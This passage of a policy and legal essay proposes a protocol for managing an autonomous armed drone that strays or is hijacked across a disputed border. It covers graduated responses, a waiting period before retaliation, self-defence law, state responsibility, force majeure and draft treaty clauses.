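In a 2015 survey experiment, the political scientist James Igoe Walsh asked Americans about military missions that went wrong. They still held political and military leaders responsible when the weapon was autonomous, and they also blamed the people who designed and programmed it. An owner therefore shouldn't expect the public to accept "the machine did it" as an excuse. However, Walsh asked participants about responsibility, not about whether a foreign government was lying.

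Other experiments tested how far people trust machines. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some participants a very reliable but imperfect automated aid for a monitoring task. According to Horowitz's article, these participants did worse than those without the aid. They missed events it had not pointed out, and they followed its advice even when it was contradicted by other instruments that were always right. If the air-defence officer's own software labels the drone as an attacker, he may similarly trust that label too much when a notice contradicts it.

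Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones, sometimes with advice from a person or an algorithm. Those with a little knowledge of AI were the most likely to trust it too much, and greater experience reduced the effect. The participants were members of the public, so trained crews might do better, but the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are a reason not to assume so.

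The 2026 article builds on this work with a model in which people first trust a new technology too much, then too little, and finally about as much as it deserves. Horowitz applies the model to nuclear risk, but it also suggests that officials who think autonomous weapons almost never go wrong will dismiss an honest notice of failure, while officials who have lost faith in the technology may accept a false one too easily. If both sides were willing to publish realistic failure rates in peacetime, they would have a better starting point for judging such notices.

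A direct test would not be difficult to design. Researchers would have participants read about a drone crossing a border, randomly varying the level of tension and the evidence from the owner, then ask them to estimate the chance of an attack and choose a response. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in belief from 30% to 40%, they would need roughly 360 people in each group they compare. They could easily find that many members of the public, but not that many air-defence commanders.

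## Limiting what each side may do until the facts are known

The drone crossed the line at 02:10 and will be over the artillery at 02:20. Nobody can investigate in that time, so the neighbour has to act before it knows whether it faces a malfunction or an attack. A protocol can let the neighbour protect its gunners at once while delaying any action that could start a war.

### The ladder of responses

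The table runs from the mildest response to the most dangerous. The rules in the last column are suggestions for the mountain case.

| Response | How it could make things worse | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Track the drone | Switching on every radar along the border may look like preparation for an attack. | Always allowed |
| Warn the owner and nearby units | The officer may wait too long for a reply. | Always allowed, and expected if there is time |
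| Jam the drone | Jamming may block the owner's order to turn back and send other drones off course. | Allowed, but best avoided while the owner is trying to regain control |
| Disable it or shoot it down | Debris may hurt people, or the crew may hit the wrong aircraft. | Allowed once it crosses the line |
| Seize it or its wreckage | The owner may try to recover or destroy it first. | Allowed on the neighbour's own side, with a duty to return it |
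| Strike the base it came from | People die on the owner's side, and the owner strikes back. | Forbidden during an agreed waiting period |
| Strike elsewhere | The fighting spreads to forces that had nothing to do with the drone. | Forbidden during the same period |

The natural limit on escalation is just before the strike on the base. The milder responses affect an uncrewed drone, mostly on the neighbour's own side of the line. A strike on the base would kill people who may be trying to bring the drone back. Both governments could also see a breach, because missiles would cross the line in the other direction.

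The protocol should let the officer decide when to shoot. If the drone's missiles have a range of eight kilometres, it will be able to attack the guns shortly after 02:17. The officer may want time for a second shot if the first misses, so he would probably have to decide by 02:15. If the protocol required him to wait until a fixed time, an attacker would know how long its drone was safe.

Automated defences need the same limit. A system that fired back by itself would take only seconds to go from tracking a missile to striking the base that launched it. The parties could let such systems fire at incoming weapons but require a person to approve any shot across the line.

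### How long to wait

The waiting period has to last only until the neighbour has a better idea of whether more attacks are coming. It can't last until the facts are known, since that may take months.

A simple calculation shows what the neighbour's commanders are weighing. Let *p* be the chance that the drone is the start of a larger attack, *W* the extra harm they would suffer by waiting if it is, and *S* the harm from striking the base if the drone has only failed. Waiting is better when

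*p* × *W* < (1 − *p*) × *S*.

Suppose good evidence of a failure has lowered *p*, the probability that the attack is real, to 19%. Waiting is then better if a mistaken strike would do at least a quarter as much harm as waiting through a real attack. In a severe crisis, the same evidence might leave *p* at 66%, and the commanders should wait only if a mistaken strike would do at least about twice as much harm as waiting would.

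The protocol can improve these odds by reducing *W*. During the waiting period, the neighbour could move its guns, disperse its aircraft, send crews to shelter and put more interceptors on alert. If these steps halved the harm of waiting, the commanders in the severe crisis should wait even if a mistaken strike would do only as much harm as waiting without them. But the owner may read these steps as preparation for an attack, so the parties should agree in peacetime which are acceptable, and the neighbour should announce them as it takes them.

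Some forces could lose much more by waiting than others. Shugart's CNAS paper argues that in naval warfare with missiles, the side that attacks effectively first is likely to win, and that a surprise attack could make the smaller fleet the larger one within minutes. It adds that Chinese doctrine emphasises sudden attack, and that China's missiles would do more damage if they caught aircraft on the ground and ships in port. American and Chinese commanders at sea would therefore find a long waiting period hard to accept. Two armies with dispersed troops and dug-in guns have less to lose by waiting an hour.

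An hour seems reasonable for the mountain border because it gives the two defence ministries time to talk, the owner time to open its sealed mission file, and the neighbour time to see whether other drones turn back. The hour could start when the owner's first alert arrives. If no alert comes, the neighbour could call and wait perhaps 15 minutes, because an honest owner may not have noticed the failure. The two sides could agree to extend the period.

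It is harder to decide what happens if the drone reaches the guns and kills people. If the waiting period ended with the first death, it would cover only incidents that governments could probably have settled anyway. But few governments would promise to wait after losing a hundred soldiers. The drafters may have to accept a casualty limit, even though the number of deaths is weak evidence of whether anyone intended them.

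### What the owner owes in return

The owner must not interfere with the interception. It should keep its fighters away unless the neighbour agrees to their help, and it should not jam the neighbour's radars. The owner's other weapons must not treat the shot as an attack on them, but the neighbour can't check the owner's promise of this in advance. As the CNAS paper points out, the neighbour also can't readily verify how the owner's government will react to losing the drone. If the owner pulls its other armed drones out of range, the neighbour has to rely less on the promise.

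The owner should also recall similar drones, because whatever sent one across the line may affect the rest. "Similar" should mean any drone with the same flight software or the same suspect part, even if it has a different name and shape. While the cause is unknown, the owner should recall every drone of that type.

Armed forces already ground aircraft after peacetime accidents, but slowly. In November 2023, an Osprey, an American aircraft with tilting rotors, crashed off Japan and killed eight people. The US military took a week to ground the fleet and kept it grounded for about three months. On the mountain border, the recall must begin within minutes, so the duty officer needs authority to order it.

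Some drones may not receive the recall. Horowitz and Scharre (CNAS, 2021) compare this problem to the Battle of New Orleans, which armies fought in 1815 because news of a peace treaty had not reached them. The owner should list every drone it can't reach, with its last known position and when its fuel will run out, and accept that the neighbour may shoot those down too. The neighbour can't be sure the list is complete, because drones are small and some are hard to detect.

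Finally, the owner should not launch armed replacements. An armed drone that takes off at 02:25 to fill the gap in the patrol would look like a second wave. The owner could send unarmed drones if it announces them and keeps them well back. The neighbour should not move its own forces into the gap. The waiting period ends if either side breaks these terms or another armed drone crosses the line.

### What the law of self-defence allows

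The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other, with an exception in Article 51 for self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A state that relies on this exception must report what it has done to the Security Council immediately. The international lawyer James Green, in *Self-Defence*, reduces the main rules to three questions:

1. Did the state suffer an armed attack, meaning a grave use of force?
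2. Was a forcible response necessary, as a last resort?
3. Was it proportionate, meaning no more than the state needed to stop or repel the attack?

Necessity and proportionality come from customary law, not the text of Article 51. Lawyers usually trace their modern form to a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamship that British-Canadian forces sank in 1837. Proportionality allows the force needed to stop an attack, not damage equal to what the attack caused. If one interceptor is enough to stop the drone, the neighbour can't justify destroying a base by arguing that it is worth about as much as the artillery.

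Shooting down the drone raises few legal difficulties. Some lawyers would treat it as ordinary policing of a state's airspace, while others think any armed clash between two states' forces falls under the UN Charter's rules on force. On either view, a state may stop an armed military aircraft approaching its troops without permission. The clause that protects both sides' territorial claims should also cover interceptions.

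A strike on the base is much harder to justify. Once the drone is down, the strike is necessary only if another attack is coming. If the owner has warned the neighbour and recalled its other drones, it is hard to argue that only force would prevent another attack. A strike to punish the owner would be an armed reprisal, and the UN General Assembly declared in 1970 that states must not carry out such reprisals. The waiting period therefore requires little more restraint than the law already does.

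The protocol can't take away the right of self-defence, because the UN Charter overrides other agreements. A government that wanted to strike early would say that waiting had become too dangerous. But the two states can agree beforehand on which facts suggest that an attack is continuing, such as a second armed drone or the launch of a replacement. A government that struck without any of these signs would then find it harder to justify the strike.

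It also could not count on an honest mistake as an excuse. In January 2020, an Iranian air-defence crew mistook a Ukrainian airliner for a cruise missile and shot it down, killing 176 people. RMLNLU Law Review's *The Downing of Flight PS752* (2021) finds that states have been inconsistent about whether such a mistake excuses the use of force, and that any customary rule is at best "emerging".

### Whether an armed attack has to be intended

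If an armed attack must be deliberate, a drone malfunction isn't one, however many people it kills. The International Court of Justice has twice suggested that intent matters. In its 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment, for example, the court said it was hard to decide whether raids into Honduras and Costa Rica were armed attacks because it knew little about their circumstances or "possible motivations".

In its 2003 *Oil Platforms* judgment, the International Court of Justice considered the United States' claim that it had attacked Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988 in self-defence. The claim rested partly on a missile strike on the *Sea Isle City*, a tanker flying the American flag. The court reasoned that the missile, allegedly fired from more than 100 kilometres away, could not have been aimed at that ship, only programmed to hit some target in Kuwaiti waters. It also found that the United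 States had not shown that a mine that damaged another of its tankers was laid "with the specific intention" of harming American ships.

This reasoning would suit the owner of an autonomous weapon well, because the weapon picks its own target and the owner could often say that no person had chosen to attack the ship it sank.

Green argues that the court was wrong to require intent. Outsiders can hardly ever establish what a state intended, if a state can intend anything at all. No treaty on self-defence mentions the attacker's intent, and states don't refer to it when they judge one another's claims. The requirement would also protect a state that scattered mines across a shipping lane, because it had not meant to hit any particular country. Green notes, however, that the court never clearly said whether intent was decisive. It may have treated intent as only one sign of how grave the attack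 was.

But Green is mainly concerned with deliberate acts, such as laying mines, that hit an unintended victim. In the mountain case, perhaps nobody meant to attack anyone.

Other scholars have debated such accidents under the Charter's general ban on force. That debate bears on Article 51, because an act that isn't a use of force could hardly be an armed attack. Olivier Corten, a Belgian lawyer, argues that states don't treat a military mistake as a forbidden use of force. In 1968, for example, Swiss artillery mistakenly fired five shells into Liechtenstein during an exercise, and nobody invoked the ban. Christian Henderson also thinks a breach requires an intention to use force. Ian Brownlie disagreed, because he thought requiring intent would leave an unacceptable loophole. Tom Ruys distinguishes accidental border crossings from shots that accidentally land across a border, which he thinks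 the victim may be able to call a use of force.

It makes most sense for a protocol to consider intent when assessing necessity. The gunners' right to stop the drone shouldn't depend on its owner's intent. But if someone ordered the attack, another is much more likely to follow, and the neighbour is more likely to need to strike the base. This approach would give the neighbour a clear right to defend itself at 02:15 and a much weaker case for striking the base at 02:30.

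### How states have responded to real losses

In three well-known cases, a state lost an uncrewed vehicle to a rival's deliberate act and did not use open military force in return.

- **2016:** When the Chinese navy seized the American underwater glider off the Philippines, the survey ship that operated it was close by. China said it had recovered an unidentified object to keep shipping safe. Washington demanded the glider's return through diplomatic channels and got it back.
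- **2019:** On 20 June, Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk, a large reconnaissance drone worth well over $100 million, near the Strait of Hormuz. Each side said the drone had been on its preferred side of the edge of Iranian airspace. President Trump approved strikes on Iranian radars and missile batteries, then called them off. He said that about 150 people would have died, which was "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". American officials told reporters that the United States carried out a cyberattack on Iran instead.
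- **2023:** On 14 March, two Russian fighters dumped fuel on an American MQ-9 Reaper over the Black Sea, and one struck its propeller. Russia denied any contact. The two defence ministers spoke the next day, and the Pentagon then released video from the drone.

These cases are most useful for judging how the drone's owner might react if its neighbour shot the drone down. They suggest that a government can accept losing even an expensive machine, so it is more realistic to ask the owner not to interfere with the interception.

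These cases don't prove that the absence of a crew caused the restraint. The glider was cheap and unarmed, and Russia's nuclear weapons are a reason for caution whether or not anyone is aboard. The 2019 case is the best evidence, because Trump said the absence of a crew had made a big difference. By contrast, six months later, after rockets killed an American contractor in Iraq, the United States bombed sites belonging to the Iranian-backed militia it blamed, killing about 25 people. But the 2019 case also shows how weak the restraint can be, since by Trump's account he stopped the strikes only ten minutes before they were due.

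The attack on the USS *Stark* is closer to the neighbour's position. On 17 May 1987, during the Iran–Iraq War, an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate in the Persian Gulf with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. Iraq apologised within a day and said the pilot had mistaken the ship for an Iranian one, but it did not let American investigators question him. The United States accepted that the attack was a mistake, did not retaliate, and later received about $27 million for the families of the dead.

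A government can therefore hold back even after heavy losses if it believes the attack was a mistake. The United States had strong reasons to believe this because it favoured Iraq in the war and Iraq had no motive to attack an American ship. If Iran had fired the missiles, the United States might not have accepted the same apology.

The crew of the *Stark* had not fired at the approaching aircraft, and the US Navy afterwards stressed that captains should defend themselves sooner. In July 1988 the USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. The emphasis on firing sooner contributed to this mistake, along with other errors. A protocol that lets air-defence crews shoot early should therefore require them to check that the aircraft matches the owner's description.

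Drones may serve as Shugart's "half-rung" in a crisis, but he warns that governments may confront each other more often if they risk only machines. If both sides came to think they could attack drones without serious consequences, they would have more incidents to manage under a protocol.

### Unarmed zones

Shugart suggests that the United States and China define types of area where uncrewed vehicles would operate only unarmed. He doubts that either would accept permanent zones in named places, but thinks one or both militaries could announce zones when tensions rise. Horowitz and Scharre would keep autonomous weapons out of some areas altogether, possibly including demilitarised zones, airliner routes and areas where territorial claims overlap. They expect this to work best where both sides already acknowledge a dispute and have arrangements for keeping their forces apart.

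The mountain border meets the first condition. If each side kept its armed drones 15 kilometres back from the border, a drone flying at 180 km/h would take five minutes to reach it, giving the officer 15 minutes instead of ten. Any armed drone inside this zone would also be a clear sign that something was wrong. But the zone can't stop a faulty drone, and an officer may not be able to tell whether a drone is armed if it carries its weapons internally.

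Zones that one side declares alone can also be misused. Iraq said the *Stark* had entered its declared war zone, but the United States denied this. Russia said the Reaper had flown into an area it had closed for its war in Ukraine. A zone under the protocol should therefore restrict only the weapons of the states that declare it, and give nobody a new right to shoot.

### Human authorisation

Replying to Sisson, Kahl proposes that the US and Chinese militaries pledge to require a person's approval for any use of weapons in peacetime and routine encounters, such as when one side's aircraft or ships intercept or follow the other's. Under this pledge, a drone that lost its link couldn't receive approval and so couldn't fire, provided its software still obeyed the rule. The pledge would do less against a hacker, who could forge the approval, or against a crew that trusts a mistaken display, as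 the Patriot crews did in 2003.

A neighbouring state can't see who launched a weapon, or whether a person did. Sun warns that the human role in many supposedly supervised systems is little more than formal approval. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University wants the US and China to define "meaningful human control" together, so that they can't use the same words to justify different amounts of autonomy, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*. Even an honest pledge to keep humans in control would need an exception for defences against incoming missiles, because there may be no time for human approval.

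The same report describes Jiang's worry that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity in cyberspace, and that the other country might take the response as an attack and retaliate. A neighbour could set off such an exchange by trying to break into the drone's software to stop it. The protocol should therefore allow cyber operations during the waiting period only against the stray weapon itself, not against the owner's control network.

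### No nuclear weapons aboard

An officer who thinks a drone may be carrying a nuclear weapon has to prepare for a nuclear attack. Shugart's plan would address this fear by banning nuclear weapons on uncrewed platforms. Horowitz and Scharre suggested a similar ban in 2021, when they knew of no state that had deployed an uncrewed nuclear platform. American generals had already said they wanted crews on nuclear bombers.

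A ban on nuclear-armed drones is easiest to agree on before any state has much to give up, but that time may be passing, as Russia has spent years developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. A ban would also be hard to verify, because outsiders can't readily tell whether a vehicle carries a nuclear weapon, and the US military has a long-standing policy of not discussing whether particular ships or aircraft do. It would still be useful between states that don't intend to cheat, because it would give the officer a reason to discount the worst case.

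### A disguised first strike

A waiting period seems to reward the state that attacks first. A drone's owner could use it to destroy the neighbour's main radar, claim it had malfunctioned, and spend the hour preparing a larger attack while the neighbour held back its missiles.

This objection is strong against any rule that makes the neighbour wait before shooting at the drone, but weaker if the neighbour may shoot at once and only has to delay its strike on the base. The attacker then has to get one announced drone past a warned defence, recall its others, and launch nothing more. If it prepares a second wave, the neighbour may see the preparations, and the first armed drone to cross the line ends the waiting period. In the meantime, the neighbour can disperse the forces the attacker most wants to hit.

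The danger remains where a single attack could stop the neighbour from fighting back. Governments will probably exclude attacks on nuclear forces and their command centres from the waiting period, and the parties should keep armed drones well away from these sites. Governments may also exclude large groups of drones, but a shared fault could send thirty over the line at once, and this is one of the accidents where a waiting period would be most useful. As a compromise, the waiting period could apply to a larger group only if the owner gives the position of every drone and the drones don't converge on a target.

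### What a published limit tells an attacker

A state that promises not to strike back for an hour also tells its rival how much it will tolerate. The rival might send one drone a month to destroy something useful, and apologise each time as if the attack were an accident.

Shugart answered a related objection in Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*. He said the United States would not be "giving away much" by publishing rules for its own uncrewed vehicles, because it would probably program them that way anyway. He also argued that clear American rules would reduce the risk of accidents even if China ignored them. His reasoning is convincing for rules about how a country's own vehicles behave, but a promise about how to respond to an attack gives away more. Keeping the text secret wouldn't help, because the most likely attacker has signed it.

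A better reply is that the limit is temporary, so the attacker knows what won't happen before 03:10 but not what will happen afterwards. Rivals can also learn about each other's restraint without any agreement, as governments did in 2019 when an American president decided not to bomb Iran for shooting down a drone.

The protocol could also stop applying the waiting period after repeated incidents, say a third crossing in six months, unless the owner grounds that type of drone and lets neutral experts examine one. Without this exception, the rule would punish honest owners too. Ukraine would have passed that limit in Estonia, whose government did not think that Ukraine was attacking it.

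## Whether the protocol binds a state whose weapon has failed or been hacked

When the drone crosses the line at 02:10, its owner cannot make it turn. A sceptical lawyer might conclude that the protocol has just stopped working, because the owner promised that its weapons would behave in certain ways and can no longer keep that promise. On this view, the neighbour has only a signed agreement when it needs something better.

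This treats three questions as one:

1. Does the obligation still exist?
2. Has the owner breached it?
3. Can anyone still perform it?

A protocol can still bind a state that is unable to comply with it, and whether the state has breached it is a separate question. Similarly, a builder who promised to finish a house by June and falls ill in May still has a contract, even though he can't do the work, and may or may not have broken it.

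If the protocol is a treaty, the obligation almost certainly still exists. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state end a treaty for impossibility only when something indispensable to carrying it out has permanently disappeared, and not when the state's own breach caused the impossibility. Losing control of one drone for a night falls well short of that test. Even serious breaches don't end a treaty automatically. In 1997 the International Court of Justice found that a treaty on building dams on the Danube was still in force although both parties had repeatedly breached it.

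### The argument that it cannot bind

The sceptic argues that the protocol doesn't bind a state that has lost control of its weapon. On this view, the protocol is a promise about what the weapon will do, the state can no longer affect what it does, and a promise to do the impossible isn't binding.

Only a badly drafted protocol would be impossible for a state to follow after losing control of a weapon. Most of the duties that matter during the crisis fall on people. An officer calls the other side, a commander recalls the other drones, and a ministry opens the sealed mission file. They can do all of this even if the radio link to one aircraft is broken.

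The premise about control is true at 02:10 but was less true a month earlier, when the owner was deciding how much fuel the drone would carry, whether it would have an independent cut-off, and how quickly engineers would repair known flaws. The owner still has some influence during the flight, since it can try a second radio link and tell the air-defence officer what he is shooting at.

The premise about impossibility is mistaken because a state can answer for an event it can't prevent, by promising to bear the cost. A manufacturer can't make every washing machine last two years, but it can promise to repair any that fails in that time or return the money, and the guarantee still applies when the motor burns out.

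The argument is partly right. If a state promises only that its drone won't cross the line, the promise requires no action from anyone once the drone has crossed it. The protocol also doesn't bind a criminal gang that has taken over the drone, because the gang never signed it.

### Whose act the flight was

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles aren't a treaty, but courts treat many of them as customary law. A state commits a wrongful act when conduct that counts as its own breaches one of its obligations. It doesn't have to intend harm unless the obligation requires intent. A state whose weapon malfunctions may therefore owe compensation for an accident that would not justify another state's use of force in self-defence.

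Armed forces are part of the state, so what soldiers do in their official role counts as the state's act. Under Article 7, this is true even when they exceed their authority or disobey orders. In the leading case, two Mexican officers shot a Frenchman named Caire in Mexico after failing to extort money from him. A claims commission held Mexico responsible in 1929 because the officers had used their official status and the means that came with it. On that reasoning, a lieutenant who launches a drone without permission acts for the state that owns it, and a military technician who sabotages one during maintenance probably does too.

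A software fault is harder, because nobody decided that the drone should cross. Boutin (2022), in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, argues that state responsibility always depends on something a person did or failed to do. An operator who sits in front of a system but has no real power over the outcome may not have contributed any relevant conduct. But Boutin thinks the harm can always be traced to earlier human choices, such as adopting a system without checking that it is reliable.

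Other lawyers see no difficulty. Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, calls it "unquestionable" that what an autonomous weapon does when used by a state's armed forces is that state's act, even if the user did not intend the attack. Gaeta warns that otherwise it might become impossible to establish that states had broken the laws of war. Another proposal would treat a weapon that can rewrite its own rules as an agent of the state, much like a soldier.

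Under these views, the same state is usually responsible, but the evidence required could differ. Under Boutin's approach, the neighbour might have to identify a careless decision inside the owner's defence ministry, which it can hardly do from outside. Under Gaeta's, it would only have to show that the owner's forces were using the drone. Drafters can avoid the dispute by making each party responsible for every armed drone it launches.

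Neither argument fits a hijacked drone well. If a foreign officer is steering it, the human conduct is that officer's, not the owner's. Gaeta writes about systems that fail during a state's own attack, but once someone else has taken over, the owner's forces are no longer using the weapon. The flight then counts as the act of the hijacker's state. The owner is responsible for its own failures, such as poor security or a late warning.

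A rule based on what a weapon's owner intended would be difficult to apply in any of these cases. *Artificial Intelligence, Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) notes that accused states have often pleaded misunderstanding or operational error, and that opaque AI systems make such mental states hard, and sometimes impossible, to establish. A protocol is safer if its duties depend on times, positions and messages.

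### Force majeure and the other excuses

The Commission's articles excuse a state in a few circumstances, even when an act counts as the state's own and conflicts with an obligation. The obvious excuse for a lost drone is force majeure, in Article 23, which applies when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond the state's control makes it materially impossible to comply, not just difficult. The excuse fails if the situation is due to the state's own conduct or if the state had assumed the risk.

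If a storm drives a military aircraft across a border, the state has a good claim to force majeure. In 1906, by contrast, a bullet from rifle practice on a French warship fatally wounded an American officer as his ship entered a Chinese harbour. Nobody meant to hit him, but the United States argued that proper precautions would have prevented it, and obtained compensation. A state whose drone strays across a border will want to show that its case is like the storm, while the neighbour will want to argue, as the United States did, that proper precautions would have prevented the incident.

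A successful plea of force majeure excuses the owner only while the impossibility lasts. If the operators regain the link at 02:14, they must order the drone back at once. Article 27 also leaves open whether the owner should still pay for the damage, so the plea may not settle the neighbour's main concern.

Article 24, on distress, covers someone who breaks a rule because they have no other reasonable way to save their own life or the lives of people in their care. It could excuse a pilot who makes an emergency landing across the border, but the mountain drone has nobody aboard.

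Article 25 allows a plea of necessity only if the act is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril and does not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state. A state that contributed to the emergency can't use the plea. Necessity probably wouldn't justify the owner sending a fighter over the line to destroy its drone, because the neighbour's air defences could destroy it instead, and the Commission did not intend the plea to override the rules on military force.

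Consent is a better basis for crossing the line, and Article 20 lets a state give it in advance. The owner can also consent to the interception. If it states in its notice that the neighbour may shoot the drone down if necessary, it gives up most grounds for complaining later about the loss. But consent counts only if it comes from someone with the authority to give it, so the protocol should give the duty officer that authority. Otherwise, a lawyer could later argue that a captain had no power to let another state destroy a government drone.

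### Four ways to lose the same drone

The table shows how these rules apply to four causes, assuming that the drone breached the neighbour's rights by crossing the line. In a disputed area, the owner might deny the breach too.

| Cause | Whose act is the flight? | Can the owner plead force majeure? |
|---|---|---|
| A software fault that nobody had found | The owner's, on most views | Probably not, because software faults are a familiar kind of event |
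| A known weakness that the owner had not repaired, which a hacker then used | The hacker's, but leaving the weakness open was the owner's own failure | No, if the delay was careless |
| Takeover by a third state through an unknown flaw | The third state's, if anyone can prove it | Plausibly, if the owner had taken proper care |
| Takeover by a private group through an unknown flaw | The group's, and no state's unless one directed, controlled or later adopted it | Plausibly, on the same condition |

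Albader (2023), in *Exploring the Applicability of Force Majeure for AI Mistakes in Armed Conflict*, would answer "no" in every row. The article is about violations of the laws of war, but most of its reasoning would apply equally to a border incident.

Albader argues that a state can't call a malfunction unforeseeable, because autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons are known to fail. In 2007, for example, a South African weapon malfunctioned, killing and wounding several of the country's own soldiers. Albader also argues that the failure isn't beyond the state's control, because the state chose to deploy the weapon.

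Albader concedes more about hijacking. No system is entirely secure, so a state might show that it could not have prevented the takeover or stopped the weapon afterwards. Albader argues that the plea still fails, because a state that deploys such a weapon assumes the risk of hijacking. Otherwise, governments could escape responsibility whenever someone hacked their weapons.

The foreseeability argument is persuasive. An event doesn't count as unforeseen if it is of an easily foreseeable kind. A state that has programmed a fallback for lost links and agreed on a form for reporting its weapon's failure can hardly claim that it foresaw neither. Signing the protocol therefore makes it harder to plead that such an event was unforeseen. But Article 23 also covers an irresistible force, even a foreseeable one, and a skilled takeover of the weapon might qualify.

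The argument from deployment would also rule out force majeure for aircraft caught in the storm, since the state could have kept them on the ground that day, yet lawyers accept force majeure in that case. According to the Commission's commentary, a state's acceptance of risk must be unequivocal and directed towards those to whom it owes the obligation. A state that buys drones and flies them near a border doesn't obviously tell its neighbour that it will take responsibility for what hackers do with them. The worry that states will escape responsibility is a good reason to write a different rule, but it isn't evidence that the rule already exists.

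Drafters who like Albader's result can write it into the protocol, because states may agree to give up the right to plead force majeure. One sentence in which each party accepts the risk of malfunction and takeover would be unequivocal and would be addressed to the states that are owed the obligation.

The protocol also needs to define a known weakness. A hack looks like bad luck if engineers found the flaw two days earlier and were still testing the repair, but like neglect if they found it two years earlier. Many real cases would fall in between, and the neighbour can't see the owner's list of known flaws. The parties could set a limit, perhaps 30 days, for repairing any flaw that would let an outsider take control, and require the owner to ground the affected drones if it misses the limit. The neutral experts who examine a failed drone could check the dates.

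A state's later statements can make it responsible for a private group's actions. When militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, the International Court of Justice found that the first attack was not Iran's act, though Iran was responsible for failing to protect the embassy. The occupation became Iran's act once its leaders had endorsed it and decided to continue it. If nationalist hackers sent the drone into the artillery and the owner's defence minister praised them on television, the owner might become responsible for an attack it hadn't ordered.

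### Conduct, result and the Corfu Channel

Lawyers distinguish obligations of result, which require a state to achieve something, from obligations of conduct, which require it to make a proper effort. "No armed drone will cross the line" is an obligation of result. "Each party will take reasonable measures to keep its drones from crossing" is an obligation of conduct, and a state that took those measures has complied even if its drone crosses.

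A promise of result can put a careful owner in breach through bad luck. A promise of effort can lead to a long argument about whether the owner did enough, and the owner has most of the evidence. A promise to call within a minute avoids both problems because it requires a definite result that depends on the owner's own officers. Drafters choosing between the two forms should therefore ask who or what must act to keep the promise.

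The usual standard for obligations of conduct is due diligence, the care one can reasonably expect from a state given the knowledge and means it had. The classic case is similar to that of the mountain drone. On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. Nobody proved who had laid the mines, but the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible in 1949 because Albania must have known about them and had warned nobody.

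The court did not presume that a state knows everything that happens on its territory. But it let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, because a state's exclusive control of its territory makes direct proof hard for outsiders to get. Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, and its lookouts would have noticed anyone laying mines nearby.

The judgment also accepted that if someone had laid the mines at the last moment, Albania might not have had time to notify all the world's shipping. But its lookouts had reported the British ships almost two hours before the explosion, long enough to warn those ships. Similarly, an owner that can't explain what has happened to its drone may still be able to warn the one command post in the drone's path.

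The mines were in Albania's own waters, while the drone has left its owner's territory. Two hours is also much longer than ten minutes. Still, the court based the duty to warn partly on "elementary considerations of humanity", which don't depend on where a weapon is. One could reasonably argue that an owner that knows its drone is heading for people must warn them even without a protocol. With a protocol, the duty wouldn't depend on that argument, and the owner would have a deadline for the warning and a telephone number to call.

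The case also applies when someone hacks a state's weapons from another state's territory. The court said a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate other states' rights. If the hijackers were working from a flat in the neighbour's capital, and the neighbour's police knew and did nothing, the weapon's owner would have its own claim against the neighbour.

### A clause that fails and one that survives

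A first draft might read like this:

> *Each Party shall ensure that autonomous weapons under its control do not cross the line or attack the forces of the other Party.*

The drafters probably added the words "under its control" to reassure a nervous ministry. But once the operators lose the drone, the owner can argue that it is no longer under their control and that the clause no longer applies. If the drafters delete those words, the clause does apply, and the owner breaches it at 02:10 without anyone having made a decision. Neither version includes an instruction for the duty officer.

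A draft treaty that Argentina and seven other states submitted in 2022 uses similar wording (summarised in Anand and Puscas, 2023, *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons*). Its article on compliance covers violations by persons, or on territory, under a party's "jurisdiction or control". That would cover hackers working inside the owner's borders, but not hackers abroad if neither they nor the place they attack is under the owner's jurisdiction or control.

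A more durable clause refers to the state that launched the weapon and lists things its people can still do:

> *1. This article applies to every armed uncrewed vehicle that a Party has launched, whether or not that Party still controls it, and whatever the cause.*
>
> *2. The launching Party shall secure its vehicles against faults and interference to the standard in Annex A, and shall monitor them during every mission.*
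>
> *3. Within one minute of learning that a vehicle is out of control and that its fallback has failed, the launching Party shall notify the other Party, even if it does not know the cause.*
>
> *4. The launching Party shall give all practicable help in disabling the vehicle. It consents to the other Party destroying the vehicle on that Party's side of the line.*
>
> *5. The launching Party shall pay for any death, injury or damage that the vehicle causes there, without proof of fault. It accepts the risk of malfunction and of interference by others, and shall not plead force majeure against payment. Payment does not admit that anyone ordered the act.*
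>
> *6. Loss of control is not in itself a breach of this article. Failure to perform paragraphs 2 to 5 is.*

Paragraph 2 places much of the owner's duty before take-off, when the owner still has choices. The United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), the Secretary-General's summary of states' views, lists measures for keeping control of a weapon: people should be able to limit its targets and the duration, area and scale of its use, and to interrupt or deactivate it. Annex A could require the owner to set these limits before take-off.

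The minute in paragraph 3 starts when the owner learns of the failure. Paragraph 2 requires monitoring because an owner could otherwise delay the start by deliberately not finding out. The neighbour could also use Albania's example to argue that if the owner normally tracks every drone closely, a claim that nobody noticed this one for twenty minutes deserves suspicion.

The clause waives force majeure only for payment. An owner should still be able to invoke it for the duty to call if an intruder has cut every line between the two command centres, but only until one line works again. An owner with a single telephone cable would have trouble blaming the intruder, since a second line is an ordinary precaution.

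Under paragraph 6, the crossing alone is not the kind of violation that Shugart feared could justify escalation. The neighbour could still complain under general international law that a military aircraft had violated its territory, so the drafters might add that the protocol's remedies come first.

Even this clause does nothing to stop the drone, and a third state that has hijacked the drone may not be a party to the protocol. Once the owner has paid, it should be free to recover the money from whoever took over the weapon, but it will seldom succeed because it would first have to prove who that was.

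### Paying without fault

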